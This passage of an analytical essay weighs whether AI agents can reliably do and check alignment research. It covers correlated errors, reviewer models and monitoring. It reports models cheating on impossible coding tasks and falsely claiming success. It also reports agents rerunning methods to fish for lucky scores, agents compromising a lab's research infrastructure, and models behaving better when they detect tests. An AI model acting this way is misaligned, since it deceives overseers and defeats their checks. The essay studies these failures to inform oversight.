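| Seeking approval leaves errors that reviewers miss | During training, a weak judge's share of wrong credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% | Whether expert reviewers of alignment research would be misled as much |
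| Agents make unfamiliar mistakes | Wen and colleagues predicted none of their agents' tricks | Whether reviewers would overlook such mistakes |
| Agents' errors are more correlated | Nine models judging pairs of sentences were worth about two independent votes, fewer than people | Whether the same holds for research conclusions |
| There is too much work to check | Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 | How many more errors this lets through |
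| People cannot follow the arguments | None | The whole step |
| Trial and error is unsafe | None | The whole step |

Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These rates show that models can behave badly when they can't succeed, but not that reviewers would miss it.

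No study has compared the number of undetected errors in AI-written and human-written alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of agents. Their argument does not depend on agents deliberately sabotaging research, though sabotage would make the problem worse.

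### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. They don't estimate how much this shared assumption could matter.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a system is safe, and each paper favours safety by 2 to 1. If the papers are independent, the assessor can multiply the odds:

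2^10 : 1 = 1,024 : 1.

The chance that the system is unsafe is then 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten results depend entirely on the shared assumption, so they would always agree. Ten papers then provide no more evidence than one, so the odds are still 2 to 1 and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 33%.

Even a small chance that papers share an assumption can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose each of ten papers has a two-in-three chance of favouring safety if the system is safe, and a one-in-three chance if it is unsafe. An assessor starts with even odds that the system is safe and a 10% chance that the papers all depend on one assumption, and otherwise treats them as independent. If all ten favour safety, the chance that the system is unsafe is still about 29%. Ten independent papers would all favour safety less than 2% of the time even if the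 system were safe, so their agreement is strong evidence that they share an assumption.

A reviewer model that read each paper separately could correctly approve all ten without preventing this mistake. To prevent it, the model would have to read them together and recognise what they have in common, which may not be written in any of them. Agents may make this problem worse by pursuing similar ideas. When Wen and colleagues did not assign their agents different starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches.

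Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives four arguments against severe, hidden misalignment, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, several of these arguments could fail together.

An assessor could reduce the problem by relying on only a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. The assessor could also map which results depend on which assumptions, but there may be assumptions that nobody knows about. Scalable oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems, split a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't have a good way to recombine the answers when the errors in those answers are correlated.

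### The case for automating alignment research

Supporters of automation can accept much of this argument and still think agents will help. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research and help build defences against dangerous systems, but it says that it does not yet know how to reach fully automated, aligned self-improvement safely, and that safety research may not keep pace with capabilities.

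One argument for automation is that checking research takes less work than producing it. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. Their first-hand account is useful evidence, but they did not measure how many errors they missed. They also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

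Whether checking research is easier than doing it depends on the flaw and on whether the reviewer can see the research record. Checking can also offset much of the work that agents save. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report from OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated old scientific software, but much of the effort shifted from writing code to verifying results.

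Another argument is that much alignment work does have clear tests. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them entirely.

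Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original scores and perfect ones. The leading method for each kind of misbehaviour also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because their figure is based on the best of roughly 150 attempts per run and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

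The experiment also shows how to make agents' work easier to check. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. The system froze the paper, and a reviewer model compared it with the code. Afterwards, reviewer models read the agents' full working records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The true rate may be higher, since the reviewers may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that future agents may try harder to avoid detection.

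Research with a clear score can still contain statistical mistakes. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop in general ability, but their samples were small enough that a drop of around 11 points could pass this check. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers disclose this and say that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

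They also ran a small version of the plan, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging, but the score comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. A result on a test it had not optimised for would be stronger evidence.

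Crisp tests can therefore support a large amount of useful alignment research, but developers cannot tell from the scores whether the tests cover every important failure, or whether good scores will predict behaviour in a more powerful system. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, and that agents cannot improve a score for a failure that has no benchmark. They also found that the agents tended to converge on one training method for each kind of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, so many successful experiments may provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

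Supporters can also point out that human research is flawed. Reviewers at the BMJ found only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that human alignment research contains undetected mistakes. It would therefore be fairer to compare agents with the people who would otherwise do the work than with perfect researchers. Agents could improve that research overall if they ran more replications and kept complete records. But replacing people with agents will not correct a mistaken assumption that both share.

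Trial and error also still works to some extent. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions or take obviously deceptive actions. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system, added restrictions and paused some training for two weeks. Developers can learn from failures like this while the damage is limited. The disagreement is about whether those lessons will apply to systems capable enough to hide their failures or cause irreversible harm.

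### What reviewer models can do now

Developers can already use reviewer models for triage, which means deciding what people should look at first. Anthropic's monitors do this when they select about 50 transcripts a week for human review. A model can be useful for triage even if it misses many problems, as long as people also check a random sample of the work it did not flag.

Reviewer models are also useful for checking numbers, as long as a person follows up the ones they cannot confirm.

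Auditing logs is another good use of language models, especially for finding undisclosed selection. The reviewers in Chen and colleagues' experiment found agents that reran methods to get a lucky score. Such audits depend on complete logs, so developers need to keep the logs where the agents cannot edit them.

The evidence does not justify letting a reviewer model approve a safety claim on its own. Even with the code and logs, the older model that Luo and colleagues tested missed a third of the projects with post-hoc selection. Newer models may do better, but even the best model on *Tampered ML* often preferred a flawed experiment to a sound one. A second or third model may miss the same problem, and agents trained on the reviewers' verdicts may learn to exploit the reviewers' weaknesses.

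Before relying on a claim that a system is safe, people need to identify the assumptions that the supporting studies share and look for new evidence that could disprove them. If they cannot test an important assumption safely, their risk estimate should stay high enough to reflect that, however many papers the reviewer model has approved.
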